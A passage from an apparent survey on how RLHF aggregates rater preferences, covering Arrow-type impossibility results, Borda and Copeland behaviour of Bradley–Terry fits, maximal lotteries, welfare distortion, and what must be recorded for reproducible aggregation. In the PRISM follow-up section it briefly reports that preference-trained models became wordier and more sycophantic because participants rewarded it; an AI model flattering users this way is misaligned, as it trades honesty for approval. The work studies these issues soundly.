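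The theorem covers rules that satisfy independence and decide every pair, even if the results form a cycle. With three alternatives, the rules that never produce cycles either copy one rater's ranking, reverse it, or always put a fixed alternative first or last and leave the other two to a vote. Let ε be the share of profiles on which a rule differs from the nearest rule that never cycles. The table gives lower bounds on the probability of a cycle, assuming every rater chooses independently among the six rankings with equal probability. C is a positive constant that differs between rows but does not depend on the number of raters.

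| Result | Rules covered | The probability of a cycle is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai | Each pair goes either way with probability one half | C × ε |
| Mossel | All rules that satisfy independence | exp(−C/ε²¹) |
| Keller | All rules that satisfy independence | C × ε³ |

*A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem* (Kalai, 2002) introduced the method behind these results. *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Keller, 2010) improved Mossel's bound and showed that the exponent of 3 is essentially the best possible. For k alternatives, Keller's bound becomes C × (ε/k²)³.

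Mossel's proof uses each rater's influence on a pair, which is the chance that changing her preference on that pair changes the result. If one rater has noticeable influence on A against B and another has noticeable influence on B against C, there is a reasonable chance that both are pivotal at once, and some combination of their rankings then produces a cycle. If nobody has much influence, the rule behaves like a vote with a threshold, and cycles arise as they do under majority rule. Otherwise, one rater has nearly all the influence and is almost a dictator.

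The bounds show that the problem doesn't disappear, but not how large it is. Keller describes the constant as extremely low, and *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) gives an estimate of it that involves 2 to the power −10,000,000.

The figures are more informative for rules that treat the alternatives evenly. With three raters, pairwise majority produces a cycle in 12 of the 216 profiles without ties, or 5.6%. As the number of raters grows, the figure rises to about 8.8%, a limit that Georges-Théodule Guilbaud calculated in 1952. No balanced rule that gives all raters the same power can do much better. According to a 2003 review of Kalai's paper, the probability of a consistent ranking under such rules is at most 0.9192 in the limit, so cycles occur at least 8% of the time. *On the probability of a rational outcome for generalized social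 welfare functions* shows that cycles occur at most 25% of the time if a rule is balanced and extra support never hurts an alternative.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. In such a population every pair of alternatives is exactly tied, so chance differences in who votes decide each majority. Mossel's result also covers other distributions in which every ranking can occur and is as likely as its reverse, but every pair is tied in those too.

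If no pair is tied in the population, a large electorate drawn from it reproduces the population's majorities. In electorates drawn from the 45/35/20 population, the chance of a majority cycle approaches 100% as they grow. If 60% of the population ranks A, B, C and each of the other five rankings has 8%, the chance approaches zero. Majority rule then returns A, B, C almost every time, so it differs little from a rule that ignores the ballots, which is why the result is consistent with Arrow's theorem. The division of opinion therefore matters more than the number of raters when choosing a rule.

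### Sampling issues as well as raters

A population may have to settle so many issues that nobody can ask even one rater about all of them. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models this by drawing an issue at random and then drawing a random rater's preference on it. A rule must use finitely many of these draws to decide all the issues together. Some combinations of decisions may be impossible, as when a national budget limits which projects different provinces can build. Qiu's applications range from juries and legislatures to datasets for training AI systems.

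When every issue is a yes-or-no question, Qiu's majority rule chooses the possible package that agrees with the most sampled answers. Hoeffding's inequality alone doesn't show that this package fits the population, because the rule chose it to fit the sample. Suppose there are 1,000 equally important issues, every package is possible, and the population is evenly split on each issue. With 1,000 draws, about 37% of the issues never come up, and many others come up only once. The best-fitting package agrees with about 84% of the sampled answers but with only 50% of the population's.

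The sample therefore has to grow with the variety of possible packages. Qiu measures this variety by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which here is the size of the largest set of issues on which the packages include every combination of answers. It is 1,000 in the example, but at most 3 if there are only ten possible packages, because four issues have 16 combinations. If d is the VC dimension, and we want all packages' agreement with the sample to be within ε of their agreement with the population, except with probability δ, the number of draws must be at least

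(c/ε²) × d × (log d + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where c is a constant. Qiu doesn't give its value, so the formula shows how the cost grows but doesn't yield a sample size. With enough draws, the chosen package agrees with the population nearly as often as the best possible package does, to within 2ε. This is an average over issues, so a good result is compatible with a very unpopular decision on an issue that rarely comes up.

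When issues have three or more outcomes, an Arrow-like impossibility returns. Qiu considers rules that rank the outcomes for each issue, and requires three conditions to hold with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, its ranking of two outcomes must depend only on how the population divides between them, and it must settle on an order whenever that division isn't exactly even. If all combinations of rankings are possible, no rule meets all three conditions. In the earlier example, the three equal blocks never divide evenly on any pair, so the rule must settle on an order for every pair when the sample is large. One block would then have to be a dictator, which is impossible because the rule doesn't distinguish between the blocks.

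Restrictions on the possible packages can remove the impossibility, and Qiu identifies which ones do. Suppose a jury ranks acquittal, community service and imprisonment for several defendants. One stole $5,000 and another stole $50,000, and the jury must not treat the smaller theft more harshly. Moving a milder outcome up the ranking for the smaller theft never breaks this requirement, but moving a harsher one up might. Qiu calls an order of two outcomes privileged if switching to it never turns a possible package into an impossible one. The impossibility arises when the privileged orders for some issue form a cycle of three or more outcomes. For the smaller theft, every privileged order ranks the milder outcome above the harsher one, so there is no cycle. But if the same jury also tries an unrelated fraud case in which any ranking is acceptable, every order in that case is privileged, so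 there is a cycle and the impossibility applies again.

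## How preference data for training AI systems is aggregated

Developers train language models partly on people's comparisons of the models' answers. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), combines comparisons from many raters into one score for each answer, then trains the model to give answers with high scores. Raters often disagree, so the scoring step aggregates their preferences even if the developer never chose an aggregation rule. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the rule it follows is the Borda count.

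### From comparisons to a trained system

Halpern and colleagues describe the standard pipeline, in which a rater picks the better of two responses to a prompt, such as a user's question. The developer records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. If a rater ranks several responses instead, the developer can split the ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses gives six comparisons.

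The raters form a finite pool. Developers have recruited them through services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*). Each rater sees only a few of the responses, and *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that nothing guarantees which raters judge which responses. The developer therefore never has a full profile, meaning every rater's ranking of every response.

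The next step is to fit a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and assumes that a rater prefers y to y′ with probability

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Suppose there are n comparisons, and that in comparison k a rater preferred response yₖ⁺ to response yₖ⁻ for prompt xₖ. The likelihood of the data is then

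σ(r(x₁, y₁⁺) − r(x₁, y₁⁻)) × … × σ(r(xₙ, yₙ⁺) − r(xₙ, yₙ⁻)).

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make this product as large as possible. A neural network called the reward model computes the scores, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared.

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce responses with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If this step worked perfectly, the new probability of each response would be proportional to its old probability times exp(β × r(x, y)), where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x and β sets how strongly the scores count. When β is large, even a small difference in score can greatly change the model's behaviour.

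The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement between raters as noise around one shared set of scores. If 60% of comparisons favour a response, the fit is the same whether every rater leans slightly towards it or 60% of raters firmly prefer it and 40% firmly oppose it.

### Where infinitely many raters come in

Theorems about the pipeline often assume unlimited data, although every dataset is finite. Under this assumption, the share of raters who prefer one response to another is known exactly, and the result does not depend on chance.

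Dai and Fleisig model each rater as a random draw from a wider population, so the aggregated result is an estimate of what that population prefers. The estimate can be poor no matter how many comparisons are collected, because the raters may not resemble the people who use the system. Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) reported that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals.

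Simulation comes closest to providing an endless list of raters. Conitzer and colleagues propose training a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response. A developer could then generate any number of sets of characteristics and have the simulated raters vote, even each time a user sends a prompt. In a related method called constitutional AI, a language model compares responses using written principles.

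A program that computes simulated rater n's ranking from the number n describes an infinite electorate of the kind Mihara's impossibility theorem covers. The proposal by Conitzer and colleagues avoids that theorem because it uses finitely many simulated raters. But Arrow's original theorem covers finite electorates, so a designer must still choose which of its conditions to give up, however many raters the program generates.

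### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count under these conditions:

- There are unlimited comparisons.
- Each comparison uses a pair drawn evenly from a finite set of responses.
- Each response can receive any score, whatever scores the others receive.
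- The fit includes a small penalty on the squares of the scores, which ensures that a best fit exists.

The underlying mathematics is much older. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

To see why the result holds, let p(a, b) be the share of raters who prefer response a to response b. At the best fit, a tiny change to a's score can't improve the likelihood. Leaving the penalty aside, setting the derivative to zero gives

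sum of p(a, b) over all other responses b = sum of σ(r(a) − r(b)) over the same responses.

The left side is a's average Borda score, and the right side is the score the model predicts. The fit therefore matches each response's average score but may get individual pairs wrong.

Let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(b)) over all the responses, including a itself. Including a adds 1/2 to both sides, so a's Borda score plus 1/2 equals f(r(a)). Since f is the same for every response and increases with t, Borda scores and fitted scores rank the responses in the same order. The penalty adds a multiple of t to f, which still increases, so the conclusion doesn't change. If pairs aren't drawn evenly, the fit weights a response's rivals by how often they appear.

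### Five raters and three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the result with five people who rank three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. Three rank blue first, red second and green third.

Red gets two points from each of the first two raters and one from each of the other three, for 7 in total. Blue gets two points from each of those three, for 6. Green gets 2. Red wins the Borda count, although three of the five raters rank blue first.

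Without the penalty, the Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The table compares the raters' preferences with the predictions from these scores.

| Comparison | Share of raters | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |

All three predictions are wrong, but each colour's shares add up to the right total. For example, red's two shares add up to 1.4 in both columns. The fit understates red's lead over green and offsets this by overstating red's support against blue. If the language model starts out equally likely to name each colour and β is 10, it ends up naming red about 95% of the time.

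Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, using 2,048 artificial comparisons drawn from these preferences. After standard RLHF, the model named red with a probability close to 1. When they removed green from the data, it almost always named blue.

Red's victory isn't clearly a mistake, though they regard it as counterintuitive. Nobody ranks red last, while two of the five raters rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours responses that many people find acceptable over those that a narrow majority prefers. A developer might well want that for questions on which people disagree. It is harder to defend the fact that red wins only if green is among the options.

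The three raters who prefer blue could also make it win by claiming to prefer green to red. Blue would then score 6, green 5 and red 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive to misreport is a known weakness of the Borda count. Dai and Fleisig consider it less pressing when there are very many alternatives, as in language model training.

A routine step in preparing the data can also change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers take a majority vote on each pair and discard the minority's answers before fitting the model. The fitted model then ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote, known as the Copeland rule. In the colour example, blue beats both rivals, so it ranks first.

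### Whether Arrow's theorem applies

Mishra applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF. In his model, raters are voters who rank sequences of prompts and responses. He concludes that "no unique voting rule" can train AI systems while treating all raters equally, and he asks developers to disclose the rule they use.

Asking for disclosure is sensible because different rules can give very different results. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 raters and three alternatives in which three well-known rules each put a different alternative first. But Mishra's conclusion misstates the theorem. Arrow proved that no rule meets all his conditions, not that rules can't treat raters equally, as the Borda count does.

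Mishra also uses the economist Amartya Sen's theorem that if at least two people each have the final say over some pair of alternatives, then for some combinations of preferences the result must violate unanimity or leave no acceptable choice. Mishra infers that any system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. This doesn't follow, because Sen's theorem shows only that conflicts can arise, and people who agree may have none.

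His example doesn't produce a conflict either. Two raters rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and a neutral one. Rater A ranks them neutral, fascist, not fascist, and rater B ranks them not fascist, neutral, fascist. If A decides between "neutral" and "fascist", and B decides between "not fascist" and "neutral", the result is B's ranking. This is consistent with the only preference the raters share, which is for "neutral" over "fascist". There would have been a conflict if B had ranked them fascist, not fascist, neutral.

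Dai and Fleisig are more cautious about applying voting theory to RLHF. Voters in an election can rank every candidate on a fixed list, but in RLHF the possible responses are effectively unlimited and each rater compares only a few. The reward model must also score responses that nobody has seen. Dai and Fleisig warn against concluding from Arrow's theorem that public input is unworkable, and argue that the desirable conditions depend on the decision at hand.

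Because of these differences, the theorem as stated doesn't cover an actual training run. A social welfare function depends only on the raters' rankings, but the result of a training run also depends on which comparisons the developer collected.

The theorem does apply to the rule that the pipeline approaches as data accumulates. For one prompt with at least three responses, a finite group of raters, and scores that can take any value, the fitted scores rank the responses by Borda count. This rule has no dictator, and it satisfies unanimity because a response that every rater prefers to another has a higher total. As in the earlier examples, it violates independence.

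The same happens in the colour example if the two raters who rank red first move green from second place to last. Red still has 7 points, but blue now has 8 and wins, even though no rater has changed which of the two they rank higher.

The pipeline therefore violates independence. Conitzer and colleagues report that this is the condition usually relaxed, since avoiding dictators, oligarchies and raters with a veto requires some weakening of it. Developers can still choose how to weaken independence, because many rules violate it in different ways.

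### When the reward model overrides a unanimous preference

The Borda result assumes that each response can have any score. In a real reward model, the same parameters determine all the scores, so changing one score changes others. With this restriction, the pipeline can also violate unanimity.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied linear reward models, which score each response by a weighted sum of its numerical features. They proved that a broad class of methods for fitting these models, including the Bradley–Terry fit, can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the proof uses two responses with almost identical features, so ranking them wrongly hardly affects the overall fit.

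A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose responses differ in formality and detail. All raters like detail a little, but 60% strongly prefer formal responses and 40% strongly prefer informal ones. The data contains equal numbers of comparisons for three prompts:

| Prompt | How the first response differs from the second | Raters who prefer the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit more formal, 1 unit less detailed | 60% |
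| 2 | 2 units more formal, equally detailed | 60% |
| 3 | Equally formal, 0.01 units more detailed | 100% |

The Bradley–Terry model needs a score difference of about 0.41 to predict a share of 60%. A formality weight of about 0.2 per unit produces this difference for prompt 2, but only half of it for prompt 1. Because the first response to prompt 1 is less detailed, a negative weight on detail can supply the rest. The best fit gives formality a weight of about 0.21 and detail about −0.18. With these weights, the response to prompt 3 that every rater prefers gets the lower score.

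Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not help, because the shares in the table are already exact. Switching to another method in the class that Ge and colleagues studied would not guarantee unanimity either. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result beyond linear models. These theorems show that such cases exist, but not how often they occur in practice.

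Researchers have proposed remedies. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that Ge and colleagues adapted a rule from voting theory to guarantee both unanimity and agreement with majority preferences in the linear setting. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that, on artificial and real data, violated these two conditions less often than the linear Bradley–Terry fit did. The paper leaves open how to run the algorithm efficiently with many responses and how to extend it to non-linear models.

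The Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicates, a common problem here because a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight in the fit to responses that resemble many others. Halpern and colleagues explain that this guarantees stable scores when someone adds a near-copy, but the developer has to decide how to measure similarity between responses.

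### Training towards a maximal lottery

A maximal lottery is computed directly from the majority margins, without scoring each response. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to training, where the goal is a language model whose responses do as well as possible in pairwise comparisons against the strongest opposing model. For one prompt with finitely many responses and no penalty for departing from the original model, the solution is a maximal lottery.

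Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved this connection and compared the two approaches in their colour experiments. For the second, they used Self-Play Preference Optimization, in which the model competes against its own responses.

| Artificial population | Standard RLHF | Training towards a maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
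| The same raters without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three equal groups whose majorities form a cycle | One arbitrary colour, green in this run | Each colour about a third of the time |

These results agree with the theory, but the experiments used one small model, one prompt and three one-word answers. They don't show whether the method would work as well with long responses to many prompts. The proof assumes that indifferent raters choose at random. If they tend to pick whichever response comes first, the developer has to correct for that, for instance by randomising the order.

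Halpern and colleagues point out that the protection maximal lotteries give against duplicates covers exact copies but can fail for near-copies, however close. The method also favours majorities. In the colour example, the model almost never names red, although red is the only colour that no rater ranks last.

### How much comparisons can reveal about welfare

Comparisons show which response a rater prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

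Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when a response includes a certain piece of information, and 20% gain 10 units. Including it raises the average benefit by 1.2 units. If the minority gained only 2 units each, including it would lower the average by 0.4. If users always pick the response they prefer, 80% choose the response without the information in both cases, so the comparisons are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always use comparisons alone to rank responses by average benefit.

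A rule can still limit how far its result falls short of the best possible average benefit. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured this shortfall by distortion, which is the best possible average divided by the average that the rule achieves, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues summarise the results for benefits between 0 and 1, where a rater prefers a response that is better by d with probability σ(η × d), and η measures how reliably raters notice differences.

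| Rule | Worst-case distortion when η is large |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fit without a penalty for changing the original model | At least about η, at most a constant times η² |
| Maximal lottery | At most about η/2 |
| Any rule that uses one comparison per rater | At least about η/2 |

If η is 20, a rater prefers a response that is better by 0.1 about 88% of the time. The formulas then suggest a worst-case distortion of roughly 10 for a maximal lottery and at least 20 for the Bradley–Terry fit. The maximal lottery is close to the best that any rule can do with this data. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning keeps its guarantee when training penalizes changes to the original model, as long as the resulting model is compared only with models that have changed no more than it has. These worst-case results don't show how much benefit is lost in a typical training run.

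The bounds get worse as raters become more reliable because vote shares then carry less information about strength of preference. When η is small, a larger difference in benefit produces a noticeably larger share of votes. When η is large, raters almost always pick the better response whether the difference is large or small, so the shares no longer reflect its size.

Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater isn't enough to distinguish a population where everyone is indifferent from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the distribution of rater types. A developer could then choose a goal other than the highest average, such as one that gives more weight to people who would otherwise do badly.

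### Keeping disagreement in the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores. They used a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A standard reward model combines these two criteria without information about which one applied to each comparison.

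The researchers measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response higher than a safe one on prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They also measured how often each reward model gave the higher score to the response that raters judged more helpful on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
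| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both kinds of data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging responses by the low end of the range penalises those that do well on one criterion and badly on the other. This nearly halved the rate of harmful choices compared with the standard model trained on the same data, but lowered agreement about helpfulness by two percentage points. The experiment tested only the reward models' choices and did not involve training a chatbot on the new scores.

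Conitzer and colleagues suggest making the aggregation rule explicit instead, although this requires several raters for each prompt. Each rater would rank the same responses, and the developer would choose a social welfare function to combine the rankings before fitting a reward model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) still lists certifying and auditing learned aggregation rules among the field's open problems.

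### Whether anyone proposes ultrafilter rules

A keyword search of the preprint server arXiv found no proposal to use ultrafilter rules on preference data for AI training. The only match on ultrafilters was Konieczny's 2013 mathematics text, which discusses Arrow's theorem but not AI. A proposal could exist elsewhere, but the survey by Halpern and colleagues doesn't mention one.

Developers are unlikely to aggregate preference data with a rule built on a free ultrafilter, because under such a rule no finite group of raters can affect the result, and every preference dataset comes from a finite group. A developer who used one could reverse every answer in the dataset without changing the result.

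## What must be recorded so that an aggregation of preference data can be reproduced

Reproducing an aggregation can mean rerunning it, repeating it or verifying it. Rerunning means applying the same code to the same ballots and getting the same scores. Repeating means running the study again with new raters and getting similar scores. Verifying means letting someone who distrusts the developer confirm that the announced scores follow from the ballots.

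A method can meet one of these requirements and fail another. The rule "copy rater 0" gives the same result on every rerun, but a new study has a different rater 0 and may get a different result. Large random samples give similar shares each time, but if the developer deletes the ballots after counting them, no outsider can verify the count.

To rerun an aggregation, another team needs the ballots, the code and its settings. To repeat the study, they need to know how the developer chose the raters and the responses. To verify the result, they need everything required for a rerun, plus evidence that the ballots are genuine and complete and that the developer fixed the rule before seeing the result. The table lists what to keep.

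| What to keep | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Target population and recruitment method | A new study draws on different people, and nobody can tell whether opinions have changed |
| A pseudonymous identity for each rater | A few busy raters look like many, so the margin of error comes out too small |
| The responses on offer and how often each pair appeared | The fitted order can reverse although no rater disagrees with their earlier answers |
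| Ties, skipped questions and discarded answers | Two analysts treat the same blank differently and name different winners |
| The exact rule and the version of the code | The same ballots support several winners |
| Random seeds, hardware and numerical precision | The same code gives different scores |
| A margin of error and what it covers | Chance differences look like real ones |

### How often each pair appears

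In the earlier example of five raters and three colours, two raters rank red, green, blue, and three rank blue, red, green. A developer could collect comparisons that match these preferences exactly under two designs, the second of which shows the blue–red pair ten times as often as the others.

| Pair | Wins, even design | Wins, uneven design |
|---|---|---|
| Red–green | 100–0 | 100–0 |
| Blue–green | 60–40 | 60–40 |
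| Blue–red | 60–40 | 600–400 |

The Bradley–Terry fit chooses scores that reproduce each colour's total number of wins. If green's score is 0, red's is r and blue's is b, the even design gives

100σ(r) + 100σ(r − b) = 140 and 100σ(b) + 100σ(b − r) = 120.

This gives the same scores as before, about 1.55 for red and 1.24 for blue, so red leads by 0.31. The uneven design gives

100σ(r) + 1,000σ(r − b) = 500 and 100σ(b) + 1,000σ(b − r) = 660.

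Now red scores about 1.24 and blue 1.55, so blue leads by 0.31. The two colours tie when the blue–red pair appears exactly twice as often as each of the other pairs. With the training settings used earlier (β = 10), a model trained on the first design outputs red about 95% of the time, and one trained on the second outputs blue about 96% of the time.

Both datasets contain the same percentages, so reporting the percentage for each pair, such as "60% preferred blue to red", is not enough to rerun the fit.

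A developer can end up with the uneven design by accident. If a language model generates the responses and names red and blue ten times as often as green, pairs drawn at random from its output have these proportions. The record should therefore identify the model, its settings and its instructions.

In the extreme case, the model never produces the response that some raters would prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model produces only secular answers, no number of raters can reveal the preference for a faith-affirming one.

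One study surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences in values within each country. It then sampled language models' responses to everyday prompts in sets of four. On average, only 15% of the sets included a response that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised economic and physical security. When a model was asked to write four responses representing diverse values, these figures rose to 60% and 53%. A team that repeated a study with similar raters but gave the model a different instruction could therefore get a different result.

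The raters' own answers can also determine what they see next. In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of language models, participants first rated responses from up to four models, then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). At each later turn, they rated two responses from that model alone. An analyst needs a log of every screen to reconstruct how often each pair appeared.

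### Ties, blanks and the choice of rule

Suppose systems A and B split their 100 comparisons evenly. A beats C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 28 to 12 with 60 ties. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, A has 110 wins and B has 108, so A comes first. If the analyst drops ties, only 40 comparisons between B and C remain, and B wins 70% of them. The Bradley–Terry fit then puts B ahead of A by about 0.09 in log-odds.

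Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two language models' answers, counts a win as two wins and a tie as one win and one loss, so a tie is worth half a win to each model. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that Chatbot Arena's developers also suggested dropping ties. An empty field in a data file is worse than either convention, because it could mean a tie, a skipped question or a pair that the rater never saw.

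The number of ties can depend on how the software reads an answer. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) had a language model score pairs of responses to 60,829 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. When the model wrote whole numbers, 14.7% of the pairs tied. When the researchers instead averaged the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, no pairs tied. In another version, the model reasoned before writing a whole number, and more than 20,000 of about 486,000 requests returned no readable score. Anyone who reruns such a study needs to know what happened to those missing scores.

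The choice of rule matters even when every ballot is complete. The rankings in the 23-rater example from Conitzer and colleagues are:

| Raters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

An operator who chooses the rule after seeing these ballots can make A, B or C win. Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Under ranked pairs, B wins because the majorities form a cycle and the rule drops the narrowest of them, A over B.

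The name of the aggregation rule is not always enough to reproduce a result. For example, "Bradley–Terry" does not specify how to treat ties, how large a penalty to place on the scores, or whether to take a majority vote on each pair first. Keeping the exact version of the code preserves these choices, including any the developer made without noticing.

### Why individual raters matter

The record must link each rater's answers if we want to tell whether raters firmly disagree with each other or are all unsure. A Bradley–Terry fit can't distinguish these cases, but we can by asking each rater the same question twice. If 60% of answers favour x over y, a rater's two answers always match when raters hold firm preferences, but match only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time when all raters are equally unsure and answer independently each time.

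An average omits the same information. A mean score of 3 from five raters could come from five 3s, or from two 1s, a 3 and two 5s. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, originally contained only the mean scores of five annotators, but an update added their individual scores.

Rater identities also affect the margin of error. Suppose 100 raters each answer 50 questions, giving 5,000 answers. If the answers were independent, the 95% margin of error for an evenly split question would be about 1.4 percentage points. But one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 5,000 answers then carry as much information as about 850 independent ones, and the margin of error rises to 3.4 points. Estimating this correlation requires a record of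 which answers came from the same rater.

Researchers who record raters' identities can also link their answers across studies. Two years after the original PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues re-recruited 530 of its 1,500 participants and, with their consent, linked their new answers to their old ones. Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which. One had been trained on everyone's earlier preferences and another adapted to that participant's own. Participants preferred both to a generic model, but personal adaptation added little. This suggests that the old data still had some value, although the trained models were also wordier and more sycophantic, traits that participants rewarded. The participants who returned may also differ from those who didn't.

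The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. The simulated raters ranked the models in broadly the same order as the real ones. But on individual judgements, they matched people far less well than people matched themselves, and position on the screen influenced them more. Simulated raters are therefore a poor substitute for new people when repeating a study, even if they produce the same overall ranking.

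### Random seeds and rounding

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. In training, it can determine a model's initial weights and the order of the training data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* measured the seed's effect by training a reward model five times with different seeds, then five times with the same seed, 42. The table shows how much each set of runs improved on the starting model in a standard reward-model test, with standard deviations. "Ties" tests how the model handles answers of similar quality.

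| Part of the test | Five different seeds | Five runs with seed 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.453 ± 0.036 | 0.546 ± 0.006 |
| Focus | 0.495 ± 0.029 | 0.444 ± 0.006 |
| Ties | 0.253 ± 0.072 | 0.252 ± 0.008 |
| Average of all six parts | 0.298 ± 0.011 | 0.292 ± 0.004 |

With seed 42, the safety gain is about 0.55 on nearly every run, but the average over different seeds is 0.45. Someone who only reran the published code would confirm the higher figure. Recording the seed lets others repeat the run, but they need to try several seeds to find out whether the result depends on the seed.

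Using the same seed doesn't guarantee identical results. The researchers also trained language models with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The average score had a standard deviation of 0.003 across five seeds and 0.004 across five runs with one seed, so fixing the seed did not visibly reduce the variation. They attribute the remaining variation to software and rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors that split up a long sum may add the parts in a different order each time, and training can amplify the differences.

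An exact rerun may therefore require the same hardware and software, with settings that fix the order of operations. Otherwise the developer should state how closely a rerun must match the original result. A tally of whole-number points, such as the Borda count of the 23 ballots, doesn't have this problem.

Reward models can also disagree about particular responses. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) partly trained one model on about 50,000 comparisons, then froze most of it and trained ten separate final layers on the same data. Across four sets of test prompts, the variance of the ten scores for a preferred response averaged more than 4, or a standard deviation of about 2. For comparison, a score lead of 2 over another response predicts 88% support.

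Shifting all the scores by the same amount wouldn't change the predictions, which depend only on differences between scores. But in the experiment, the gaps between the scores of preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially. The ten final layers share most of one model, so the experiment doesn't show how much ten fully separate models would differ.

A single overall score can hide variation between training runs. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, reports two runs of a preference-training method that differed only in their seed. Their overall scores were 47.8% and 50.3%, but on 200 questions of one length they scored 35.0% and 41.5%, a difference of 13 questions. Two runs of another method both scored 57.2% overall but differed by two points on the same 200 questions.

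Seeds also affect the political opinions a model expresses. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three language models on data with eleven political mixtures, using five training procedures and three seeds. The typical standard deviation of the models' agreement with Democratic positions ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and procedure. The larger figures may occur because, in reinforcement learning, the model generates some of its own training responses, so a different seed can lead to different responses and rewards even with the same data.

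### How few votes can change the leader

Huang and colleagues tested how much language model leaderboards, which usually rank models by Bradley–Terry scores, depend on individual votes. They took two closely ranked models, estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between them, removed the votes that most favored the higher-ranked model, and fitted the scores again. They counted a reversal only if it appeared in the new scores. This method can miss smaller sets of votes that would change the order, so the true minimum may be lower than the figures in the table.

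| Leaderboard | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
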